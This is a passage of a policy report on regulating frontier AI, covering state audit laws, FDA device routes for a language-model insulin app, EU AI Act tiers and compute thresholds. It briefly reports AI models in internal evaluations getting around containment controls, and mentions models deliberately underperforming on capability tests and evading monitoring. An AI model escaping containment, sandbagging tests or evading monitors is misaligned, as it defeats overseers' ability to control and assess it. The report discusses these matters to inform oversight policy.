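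Signing the accord is easy for a company and gives it something to show customers and politicians. It may also reduce the pressure for a binding law, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. That possibility is probably a signatory's best reason to do the work properly, since officials could copy whatever the companies have shown to be practical. If a law became less likely, signatories would lose much of that incentive.

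The accord in its current form can't replace the Illinois audit, because a promise to hire someone is much weaker than what the state requires. Illinois will let developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own act, but only if that document requires independent audits at least roughly equivalent to the state's.

### Public contracts and uninvited researchers

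A government that buys AI can make an audit a condition of the contract without creating a new regulator. American agencies have long done something similar with cloud computing through a programme called FedRAMP. Cloud companies that want federal business generally need a security assessment, usually from an accredited private assessor they hire themselves. Such a condition gives a large supplier a strong reason to cooperate. But a developer that doesn't sell to the government can ignore it, and an agency buying a model to summarise documents may not care whether another version of the model can help design a virus.

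Researchers can also test public models without an invitation, but many tests look like misuse, and a developer that treats them as a breach of its terms can close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. But the policy does not stop companies from suing, and much AI safety testing, such as asking for dangerous information, is not security research in the usual sense.

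A legal safe harbour could protect researchers who follow agreed rules, such as reporting a flaw to the developer privately before publishing it. The developer would not choose who tested its products and would have no future contracts to offer them. The researchers would still see only what an ordinary user sees, so they could show that a safeguard fails but not that a company's private risk assessment is sound.

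### Cost, small companies and scarce auditors

The companies that Illinois covers should be able to afford the fee. A $1 million audit would cost about 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue just over $500 million, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. Massachusetts would require at least three evaluations a year. If each cost as much as an AAL-1 audit, estimated at $300,000 to $600,000, three would cost $900,000 to $1.8 million. Evaluating every catastrophic risk could easily cost more, and staff time would be an additional expense.

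Costs would also rise if each state required a different audit. Fowler said that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion". But the Massachusetts amendment repeats most of the Illinois wording on compliance audits, so one audit could probably serve both states with small changes. The extra work would come from the evaluations, which Illinois doesn't require.

Small firms are mostly exempt, because only developers that exceed both the computing and the revenue threshold need an audit. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would not normally need one. The exemption protects competition, but it also lets a small company release a very capable model without an audit. A law could address this by requiring a cheaper, narrower test from any developer, whatever its revenue, whose model showed a specific dangerous ability.

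The shortage of auditors is a more serious objection. The trade groups that opposed the Illinois bill argued that it was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or accepted safety standards. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects few candidates to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", an accounting term, but doesn't specify what those standards are for frontier AI.

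The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare and that the law will encourage people to enter the field. This is plausible, since few firms would train specialists for a service that nobody had to buy. But a legal duty creates demand for the cheapest way to comply. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill, expects that developers could use the four largest accounting firms or members of the AI Evaluator Forum such as METR and Transluce, according to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. An accounting firm could probably check whether managers signed the right forms, but it would need to bring in biologists to judge whether a published summary of a biology test was misleading.

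Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028. Trials would give new auditors practice and let companies correct mistakes early. They would also let a developer try several firms in private and keep the one it found easiest to work with. A public register of AI auditors could make it a little riskier for them to win work this way. California's AB 1405 proposed such a register, along with a way to report misconduct. A state that knew who the auditors were could start comparing their reports, though registration alone would not show whether an auditor was any good.

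## How medical device rules match requirements to risk and use

Illinois will have auditors check AI developers against rules that the developers mostly write themselves. Medical device makers have less freedom because the FDA decides what evidence a device needs. The riskier the device's stated use, the more evidence the FDA requires. An elastic bandage can go on sale with almost no evidence, while a heart valve needs clinical trials.

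### Intended use and the three classes

A product counts as a medical device in the United States if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body in certain other ways. Officials work out this *intended use* mainly from the maker's labels and advertising, though they can also consider how the maker designs and sells the product.

The FDA then sorts devices by type into three classes. All makers must follow *general controls*. A clearance letter from FDA (2025) lists the main ones: annual registration, device listing, good manufacturing practice and truthful labeling. General controls are enough for class I devices, such as bandages. Class II devices, such as infusion pumps, may also have to meet *special controls*, which the FDA writes for one type of device and which can include a particular performance test or warning. Class III devices, such as heart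 valves, generally need *premarket approval*, for which the company must prove that its own device is safe and effective.

A new kind of device starts in class III even if it is fairly harmless. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) explains that a device goes there automatically if it isn't substantially equivalent to an older one, and stays there unless the FDA reclassifies it.

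The FDA could treat the same language model in three different ways, depending on what its maker claims the product does. UpDoc, for example, is an app that talks to people with diabetes about their blood sugar. If its maker sold the software only as a coach for healthy eating and exercise, the FDA would probably consider it a low-risk wellness product and not regulate it. The company instead claims that UpDoc gives adults with type 2 diabetes instructions about insulin, following a plan set by their doctor, which puts it in class II. If the company claimed that the app could choose a patient's treatment without a doctor, it would probably find no existing device with the same use, and the app would start in class III.

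A maker can therefore reduce its obligations by claiming less for its product, but its advertising must then be limited to those claims. Officials also consider what the product does, so a maker can't avoid the rules for an insulin calculator by selling it as a wellness coach.

### Three routes to market

| Route | Devices that use it | What the maker must show | What it means for the next maker |
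|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Most class II devices that need review | The device has the same intended use as one already legally on sale, and is as safe and effective | The next maker can compare its product with this one |
| De Novo classification | New types of device with low or moderate risk | General and special controls are enough to make the device reasonably safe and effective, with clinical data if necessary | The FDA creates a new device type, and later products can use the 510(k) route |
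| Premarket approval | Class III devices | Scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that this particular device is safe and effective | The next maker needs its own approval |

A 510(k) application compares a new device with an older product, called the *predicate*. The new device may use different technology if the difference doesn't raise new kinds of safety questions and the maker has evidence that the device performs as well as the predicate.

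UpDoc took this route, using as its predicate d-Nav, an older insulin calculator that also works from a doctor's prescription. The FDA received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared the app 85 days later. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the company supplied software documentation, a hazard analysis and studies in which patients and clinicians used the app. The summary's entry for "Clinical Studies" is "Not applicable". Both products fall in a regulatory category that the FDA originally wrote for lung-function calculators.

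The lack of a clinical trial is easier to defend here because, according to the law firm Steptoe, a fixed algorithm calculates the dose while the language model handles the conversation. Engineers can check the algorithm's arithmetic without giving anyone insulin. But d-Nav had no voice or chat interface, and an app that records a spoken blood sugar reading of 117 as 170 could produce the wrong dose even if its arithmetic is correct. FDA officials judged that the user studies had dealt with such risks adequately, but their summary gives no error rates.

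De Novo applicants can't rely on a predicate, so they have to make the safety case themselves. Once their device is authorized, other companies can use it as a predicate.

### The record of clearance by similarity

Congress created this system in 1976. Devices already on sale could generally stay on the market, and new devices similar to them could be sold too. A device that the FDA clears today may therefore be linked, through a chain of comparisons, to a product whose safety the agency never reviewed.

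*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traces such chains for the netting surgeons implant to support weak tissue. Eleven meshes each had more than 100 descendants. Two dated from before 1976, and the FDA's website had no safety information on them. Six others lacked the public summary that the law requires. Summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests but gave no results, and none of the 11 had public clinical data. The FDA's private files may contain more, but surgeons can't read them.

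Small differences can also add up over a chain of comparisons. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* links this problem to the clearance of metal-on-metal hip implants. If each new version of a device fails 5 per cent more often than the last, the failure rate after ten new versions is about 1.63 times the original (1.05^10). If the maker's tests can't detect a 5 per cent difference, comparing each version with the last won't reveal the increase.

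In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded that the 510(k) process lacked the legal basis to be a reliable check on the safety and effectiveness of class II devices, and could not be turned into one. It advised the FDA to stop spending money on fixing the process and to develop a replacement that combined review before sale with better monitoring afterwards, according to Medical Xpress' *FDA should invest in developing a new medical device clearance process* (2011). The FDA kept the process, and Yale Daily News (2023) reports that more than 95 per cent of new devices now go through it.

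Raw counts of recalls prove little, though critics often cite them. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* summarises a study by Zuckerman and colleagues of 113 of the most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009, which found that 80 (71 per cent) involved devices cleared through 510(k). That percentage is lower than you would expect if 510(k) accounted for about the same share of new devices then as it does today.

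Devices with premarket approval are recalled more often than those with 510(k) clearance. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* covers devices from 2008 to 2017 and puts the probability of a recall within nine years at 32.0 per cent for devices with premarket approval and 12.6 per cent for those with 510(k) clearance. For the most serious recalls, the figures are 5.8 and 0.9 per cent. This doesn't mean that clinical trials make devices worse, because heart valves are more dangerous than bandages even after careful testing, and a fault in an implant is more likely to justify a recall.

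Comparisons among 510(k) devices are more useful. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) starts from 156 devices that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. (A Class I recall is the most serious kind, while a class I device is the least risky.) Of the 127 devices whose predicates the researchers could identify, 56 (44 per cent) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. In the next generation, devices descended from a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as devices in a matched comparison group (95 per cent confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

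The law allows device makers to use a product as a predicate if its company withdrew it voluntarily, but not if the FDA forced it off the market. Everhart and colleagues found a similar link in a second study from 2023. Devices whose makers cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81 per cent more likely than average to be recalled, according to MedTech Dive.

Neither study proves that the new devices inherited a fault. Some products are hard to make safely, and both generations could fail for unrelated reasons. But regulators can act on a sixfold difference without knowing its cause. They could ask any maker that chooses a recalled predicate to show that it has fixed the original problem. UpDoc at least stated in its application that its predicate had never had a design-related recall.

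### How much testing AI devices get

The FDA has authorised about 1,450 devices that contain AI, most of them through 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Most of the devices help doctors interpret scans.

Estimates of how many of these devices had clinical tests vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted any reported study of clinical performance and found one for 505 of 903 devices, or 56 per cent. Such a study need not follow any patients, since a company can often run its software on old scans and compare its answers with experts' answers.

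Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found trials in the public registry for only 34 of the 1,357 devices, or 2.5 per cent. Three of the trials mainly measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. The search relied on registry links in the FDA's summaries, so it will have missed trials that weren't linked there. The true number is probably higher, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that few of the devices have registered trials.

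Whether old scans are an adequate test depends on the device. They are good enough for testing software that measures the length of a bone, but they can't show whether a cancer detector helps patients, because it might mostly find tumours that would never have caused harm.

Some evidence suggests that AI devices without reported clinical validation are recalled more often. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty of them (6.3 per cent) accounted for 182 recalls, mostly for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. After adjustment for medical specialty and a few other factors, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices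 without reported validation.

Ren and colleagues found a similar gap in their raw numbers: recalls affected 7.8 per cent of devices without a clinical study and 2.6 per cent of those with one. Most of the gap disappeared when they took other features into account. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9 per cent without a clinical study and 3.7 per cent with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely. Whether the software came with hardware mattered far more. They still conclude that missing information about clinical studies is associated with a higher risk of recall, but they use a low threshold for evidence, a probability of 80 per cent.

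Recall rates alone can't justify requiring clinical studies, because a recall only happens if someone notices a fault. Listed companies made 53 per cent of the devices in Lee's study and had 92 per cent of the recalls. This might be because they rush products out, as Lee and colleagues suggest, or because they have more customers to notice faults and more staff to handle complaints.

### Approving changes in advance

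Device makers want to improve software after they sell it, but changes carry risks. Companies must file an application called a supplement to get the FDA's permission for many changes to a class III device. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* reports that each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28 per cent higher risk of recall. Devices that already have problems may need more changes, which could explain some of this association. But if a regulator reviewed every software update from scratch, it would delay repairs as well as other changes.

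A *predetermined change control plan* is a compromise between reviewing every change to a device and reviewing none. The company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results the changed device must achieve. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without submitting a new application.

UpDoc's plan is a good example, because it includes changes with real consequences. The company may add new insulin products, raise the maximum dose that a doctor can configure, or let the app adjust doses for the carbohydrates in a meal. It may also add languages and accept readings from new glucose monitors. (The FDA's summary refers to six categories of change but lists only five.)

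Before releasing any of these changes, the company must rerun its automated tests and pass all of them, have experts review the clinical effects and, where the risk justifies it, test the new version with users. Readings imported from a new source must exactly match manually entered values. The dosing calculation must stay *deterministic* (the same inputs always produce the same dose), and the core clinical decisions can't change. The company must also tell users what it has changed.

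These tests work because a fixed calculation has one right answer. A plan for a language model that phrases its advice differently each time could not require a 100 per cent match, so it would need to set an acceptable rate of bad answers and a way to measure it.

The company must file a new application for a change outside the plan only if the change is a major departure from the intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Selling the changed device without one is then illegal. Extending UpDoc to type 1 diabetes, for which the app currently must not be used, would presumably require a new application. It is less clear whether replacing the language model would. That change isn't among those listed in the FDA's summary, and the company would first have to decide whether the replacement could significantly affect safety.

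The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* says that finishing its guidance for devices in general is one of the agency's priorities for 2026.

### FDA policy on generative AI in late 2026

The FDA applies the same rules to devices that use generative AI as to other devices, and in some areas it has loosened those rules. In January 2026 it updated its guidance on wellness products and on software that supports doctors' decisions. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes the result as lighter oversight where a clinician can independently review the software's reasoning.

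It is unclear how many generative AI devices the FDA has authorised. UpDoc's maker advertises the app as the first cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models", according to Steptoe. But the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, and MedTech Dive said in September that no device on the market used the technology in a regulated way. The company's claim seems better supported, because the FDA's summary lists the app's conversation service as a component of the device. However, the summary doesn't use the words "language model", and the FDA has not judged whether the model could give safe medical advice of its own.

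In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The paper states that it is not guidance and does not change policy. It drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

The FDA's discussion paper suggests rating each function of a device on two scales. The first runs from giving general information, through telling the user what to do, to acting without supervision. The second measures how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high, although both functions only provide information. Adding "talk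 to your doctor" would not lower the rating. Sending everyone to hospital to be safe would also count as a failure.

Higher ratings would require more evidence. The company would first run *benchmarks*, standard tests of the finished product (not just the underlying model) covering areas such as medical knowledge, emergencies and attempts to push the device outside its intended use. It might then have to confirm the results in more realistic conditions, which could range from testing on past patient data to running the device silently alongside normal care to a full prospective study. For questions with no single right answer, the device might be judged against a panel of clinicians or a typical doctor.

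Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the paper doesn't discuss how to write design requirements for a device whose outputs vary. A company normally needs those requirements first, because it derives its pass marks from them.

The most contentious question the FDA asks is whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a start-up, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered similar arrangements before but has been reluctant to make them, and that it might need new legal powers to enforce the monitoring.

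Innolitics is right about what monitoring can find, but patients are exposed to each problem until it is found. The existing system is also slow to finish repairs. When Lee and colleagues ended their study, 59 per cent of the recalls of AI devices were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. Relying on monitoring after release seems reasonable for the poison ivy adviser, but much less so for software that starts stroke treatment. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) says the government is already letting some medical AI reach patients before it has been proved safe.

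The discussion paper also covers devices built on someone else's model. The FDA asks how to handle updates that the model's developer might make without the device maker's involvement. One suggestion is a confidential file in which the developer would describe the model's training data, known medical failures and plans for notifying customers of updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications without reading it. Participation would be voluntary, and the FDA concedes that developers have little incentive to disclose much.

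### A stated use, a comparable product and reports of harm

These rules work only if somebody states what the product is for. Steptoe points out that the FDA has not authorised any AI device for mental health, although therapy and companionship topped *Harvard Business Review*'s 2025 ranking of what people use generative AI for. A company that sells a general chatbot makes no medical claim, so the FDA has no obvious device type or class for the chatbot, no matter how many people use it as a therapist.

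The 510(k) route also requires a comparable older product, called a predicate. The law doesn't require proof that the predicate is safe, but if it isn't, showing that a new product is similar does little to protect patients. UpDoc can now serve as a predicate. Another company could propose a similar app in which the language model does slightly more, and a third could build on that one. If each step is small enough, the language model might end up choosing doses without anyone having tested such a model in a trial. The FDA can prevent this if its reviewers notice that a new device raises different safety questions from its predicate and send it to De Novo or premarket approval.

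Finally, the FDA needs to hear about harm, so manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices. Doctors and patients can report them too. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database of these reports and safety notices from 18 European countries. They found no reports or notices for 826 of the 903 AI devices, yet companies had recalled 22 of those 826, just over half of all the recalled devices. Some reports may exist under a different product name. Harm from a device's bad advice is also harder to trace than harm from a broken implant. For example, a patient who follows such advice and takes too much insulin may assume that the mistake was theirs.

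Checking samples of real conversations, as the FDA suggests, would not depend on patients to notice problems, but it would take a lot of work. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, clinicians who review 300 answers at random have a 26 per cent chance of seeing one. They would need to review about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance, and might have to start again whenever the model changed.

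## Binding AI standards that depend on context

Medical device rules start from the maker's statement of what its product is for, but developers of general-purpose models make no such statement. Legislators who want stricter rules for riskier uses of AI therefore have to decide what to require, which models to cover, and how to divide duties between the company that trains a model and the companies that build on it.

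### Three ways to write a requirement

Suppose legislators want to stop models from helping people make biological weapons. They could *prescribe a measure*, such as a filter that must run on all traffic. A checker would look at the settings and send a known bad request through every route into the model, including the one contractors use. This check is quick, and two checkers should get the same result. But a developer could comply with a poor filter, and would have to keep it even after someone invented a better safeguard.

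They could instead *set an outcome*, such as requiring that no more than one in 10,000 serious attempts produce dangerous help. The developer chooses how to meet the limit, and the checker has to attack the model to test it. Confirming that limit takes about 30,000 independent attempts without a failure, by the 3/n rule. The result also depends on the attackers' skill, so the standard has to specify the test as well as the limit.

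A binding standard could require a sound process. The developer would have to list the threats it considered, write down before testing what result would stop a release, and name the manager who decides. A checker would read the dated records and interview staff. This works even for risks that nobody can measure yet, such as a model sabotaging research. However, a company can follow a good process and still make a bad decision.

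The legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer studied process rules in areas such as food safety. They argued that such rules suit industries where companies differ too much for one prescribed measure and regulators can't easily measure the outcome. Frontier AI fits this description. California's SB 53 is a weak process rule because, according to a California State Assembly analysis, it prescribes no particular standards. Under a stronger rule, the state would specify the steps, and a checker could fail a company for skipping one.

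### One model in three settings

A hospital might use a model as a chatbot that advises patients, while a software firm uses the same model as a coding agent with network access and the developer's researchers use an unreleased version to design and run experiments.

No regulator could put a general-purpose AI model in a single risk class. Its developer might write "not for medical advice" in the terms while thousands of people a day ask it about their medicines. Regulators could instead classify the model by its actual use, which the developer can estimate from its logs. A company whose logs contained a million health conversations a month would struggle to argue that its product wasn't used for medicine. But some dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into networks, exist before anyone has chosen a use for the model.

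Five factors separate the settings:

| | Patient-advice chatbot | Coding agent | Unreleased research system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Injury or death, usually of one patient at a time | Break-ins or outages at many companies | Possibly the worst of all, including a copy outside anyone's control |
| Users | Many, some of them ill or frightened | Programmers, though the victims may be strangers | A limited number of staff |
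| Autonomy | Low, because a person acts on the advice | High, with hundreds of actions between human checks | Very high, with work that may run for days |
| Access | The conversation and perhaps medical records | Code, passwords and the internet | The developer's computers, training systems and model weights |
| Reversibility | The hospital can withdraw the chatbot but can't undo an overdose | Backups can restore deleted code but can't undo a leak | Nobody can recall weights that have left the building |

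An outcome standard makes sense for the chatbot. Clinicians can agree on the right answer to many medical questions, and mistakes are common enough to count. If the chatbot has a million conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000, it endangers 100 patients a month. A regulator could require the chatbot to recognise 99.9 per cent of emergencies, with a limit on false alarms. Showing that it meets this standard would take about 3,000 realistic test cases without a miss, in the languages the hospital's patients speak. Clinicians would then review samples of real conversations.

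The standard should prescribe measures for the coding agent, because small risks add up over a long task. If each action has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing damage, a task with 200 actions has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one damaging action. The firm should give the agent only the passwords it needs, limit it to approved network addresses and keep logs that the agent can't edit. A person should approve anything irreversible. Security engineers already use measures like these, and a checker can test some of them quickly, for instance by telling the agent to contact a forbidden address.

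The research system may need the strictest rules, even though it has the fewest users. The hack of Hugging Face began during OpenAI's internal security evaluations. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could test their full hacking ability, and the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. A rule that applied only on release would not have covered the models during these evaluations.

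The duties for such a system should begin when the developer first uses it internally, or earlier if the model has tools and network access during training. Prescribed measures could cover containment and the security of the weights. A process rule could require the developer to explain in writing, before switching the system on, why it expects the containment to hold.

A regulator could also require developers to report regularly on what their systems do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. The regulator could tighten containment rules as AI performed more of the research. Developers would produce these figures, so someone else would have to check them. Anthropic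 plans to let outside evaluators monitor them from inside the company.

### What to require of developers and deployers

Binding standards should assign each duty to whoever can see the problem and fix it. If a hospital gives its chatbot an outdated dosing chart, the hospital should be responsible for correcting it, because the developer can't see the error. The developer should be responsible for problems that require retraining the model, which the hospital can't do.

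| Setting | The model's developer | The organisation that deploys it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-advice chatbot | Disclose known medical failures, give warning of updates and keep the old version available for a time | Test the finished chatbot, review samples of conversations and report injuries |
| Coding agent | Measure the model's hacking ability, train it to stop when it meets a restriction and watch for misuse across customers | Limit passwords and network access, approve irreversible actions and keep logs |
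| Research system | Secure the weights and test for sabotage and attempts to escape | The same company, so a team that doesn't run the experiments should control the system's permissions |

The developer's tests and the hospital's tests can't replace each other. Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes licensed private verifiers, summarises OpenAI's advice on evaluations as being that what a model can do depends on the tools, memory and budget around it. Fathom compares testing a model alone to crash-testing an engine instead of a car. But the hospital has no way to test whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, and it shouldn't have to.

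OpenAI's paper divides security duties among four groups, including the companies that host models and the people who use them. Hosts matter most for models with public weights, because a host can shut down a dangerous copy running on its computers when the developer can't.

### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU AI Act has rules for uses of AI and a separate set for general-purpose models. The rules for uses fall into tiers.

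The top tier is a short list of banned practices. Since 2 December 2026 it has included AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator.

Below that are *high-risk* systems, which come in two kinds. Some are part of products that already need outside certification under EU law, such as many medical devices. Others have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and generally keep its logs for at least six months.

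A lower tier mostly requires transparency, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. Most other uses have few or no duties.

A hospital chatbot that recommends treatment would usually count as a medical device and as high-risk. One that gave only general health information might just have to identify itself as AI. A hospital that turned a general-purpose model into a medical product would generally take on the provider's duties, and the model's developer would have to give the hospital technical documentation.

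The coding agent would usually fall outside the high-risk tier, because software development isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The main protection against its hacking abilities comes from the rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which require the developer to assess and reduce that danger however the customer uses the model.

The Act's binding rules are weakest for the research system, even though that is the setting where the harm could be worst. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the developer must still notify the European Commission soon after it knows that a model will cross the computing threshold. Companies that signed the voluntary Code of Practice have also agreed to assess risks during development.

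### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

Many of the rules for high-risk uses aren't yet in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, moved several dates:

| Rules | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
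| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National test environments where companies can try out AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Providers' duty to mark AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties of general-purpose model developers, which had applied since August 2025.

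The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The Act's requirements are broad, and engineers need something more exact than "appropriate" accuracy. A company that follows an officially recognised *harmonised standard* is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in 2023 and originally wanted them by April 2025. After the Omnibus, the law firm Cobalt still described the standards, the compliance assessment systems and the Commission's own guidelines as under development. For general-purpose models, the Code of Practice is meant to fill the gap until a standard exists.

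The Commission had first proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the readiness of the standards, with a final deadline. Legislators instead chose fixed dates, which let companies plan but apply even if the standards aren't ready. The delay also has a lasting effect, because the high-risk rules generally don't cover systems already on the market when they take effect, unless the design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling recruitment software in November 2027 could avoid the rules for as long as it makes no significant changes to the design.

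### Which models and companies to cover

Most frontier AI laws use computing power to determine which models they cover. Training compute is a single number that a developer can estimate before training begins. Bommasani and colleagues, who advised California, compared triggers based on the developer's size, the cost of training, the model's abilities and its effects in the world. They considered training compute the most attractive measure of cost, but thought it best combined with other triggers.

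A disclosure by Anthropic on 4 December 2026 is the best evidence so far of how poorly this trigger can work. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, had used less than 10^26 operations. The threshold in both California and Illinois is 10^26.

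The method of counting doesn't explain this. California's total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Anthropic's figure also includes those stages, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post that cites a clarification on Twitter. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above the threshold.

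If Nesov is right, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53, because the law covers anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model. But Anthropic's framework and release reports would only have to cover its models above the compute threshold. A rival that never crossed the threshold would have no duties under the act, however capable its models or large its revenue.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is more likely to cover these models. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its abilities and number of business users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk.

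Any fixed number goes out of date as training methods improve. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability after t months is

C(t) = 10^26 × 2^(−t/16)

If efficiency doubled every 16 months, then after four years developers could match a model that originally took 10^26 operations with an eighth of the compute, or 1.25 × 10^25 operations. About five months later, the compute needed would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If efficiency doubled every eight months, they would need only a sixty-fourth of the original compute after four years. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the efficient models, but also older and weaker ones that hardly need scrutiny.

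A revenue threshold is easier to check and protects small firms, but revenue has little to do with danger, and the threshold responds late to growth. SB 53's heaviest duties depend on revenue in the previous calendar year, so a company that grew from $50 million to $2 billion in 2026 would not face them until 2027.

Measured capability is closest to what legislators care about. The US government has already used it informally. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, to allow time for capability assessments. But somebody has to test a model to find out whether a rule based on capability applies to it. A developer could stay outside the law if it tested its own model half-heartedly, or if the model deliberately did badly on the tests.

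OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested another measure, *pretraining loss*. It shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it skills such as solving science problems. Under the proposal, each developer would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

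Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss doesn't reflect the capabilities added by reinforcement learning. In figures from Kaplan reported by Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss alone could therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring safety problems of its own. Anthropic would combine tests of the finished model's abilities with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much it contributes to building new AI.

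Compute still works as a cheap first filter if the threshold is low. A law could require a short standard test of any model above, say, 10^25 operations, and of any smaller model that its developer advertises as matching a covered one. The results would determine which models need a full assessment. A developer might object to testing dozens of harmless models, but a short test costs far less than an audit.

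### Who sets the standard

The three main American proposals from mid-2026 all involve outside checks, but they differ on who decides what counts as safe. The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. Anthropic and OpenAI published their own proposals within about two weeks. Fathom compares them:

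| | Great American AI Act draft | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the federal testing centre sets | Safety outcomes | Safety outcomes | The method of auditing |
| Who checks | Licensed private verifiers | Qualified independent evaluators | An auditor that the developer hires |
| What happens to a dangerous model | Attorneys general can ask a court to stop it | The government can block or deter its deployment | The government can give advice |

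Under OpenAI's version, the federal testing centre, CAISSI (then called CAISI), could tell auditors to attack a model's biological safeguards for 200 hours and record every success. If the attackers succeeded three times, the standard would give no way to decide whether that was too many. Fathom prefers outcome standards for this reason. Fathom has spent two years developing the private-verifier model, so it has a stake in the debate, but its argument is sound. How much danger the public should accept is a political question, and a company that profits from an AI model shouldn't answer it alone.

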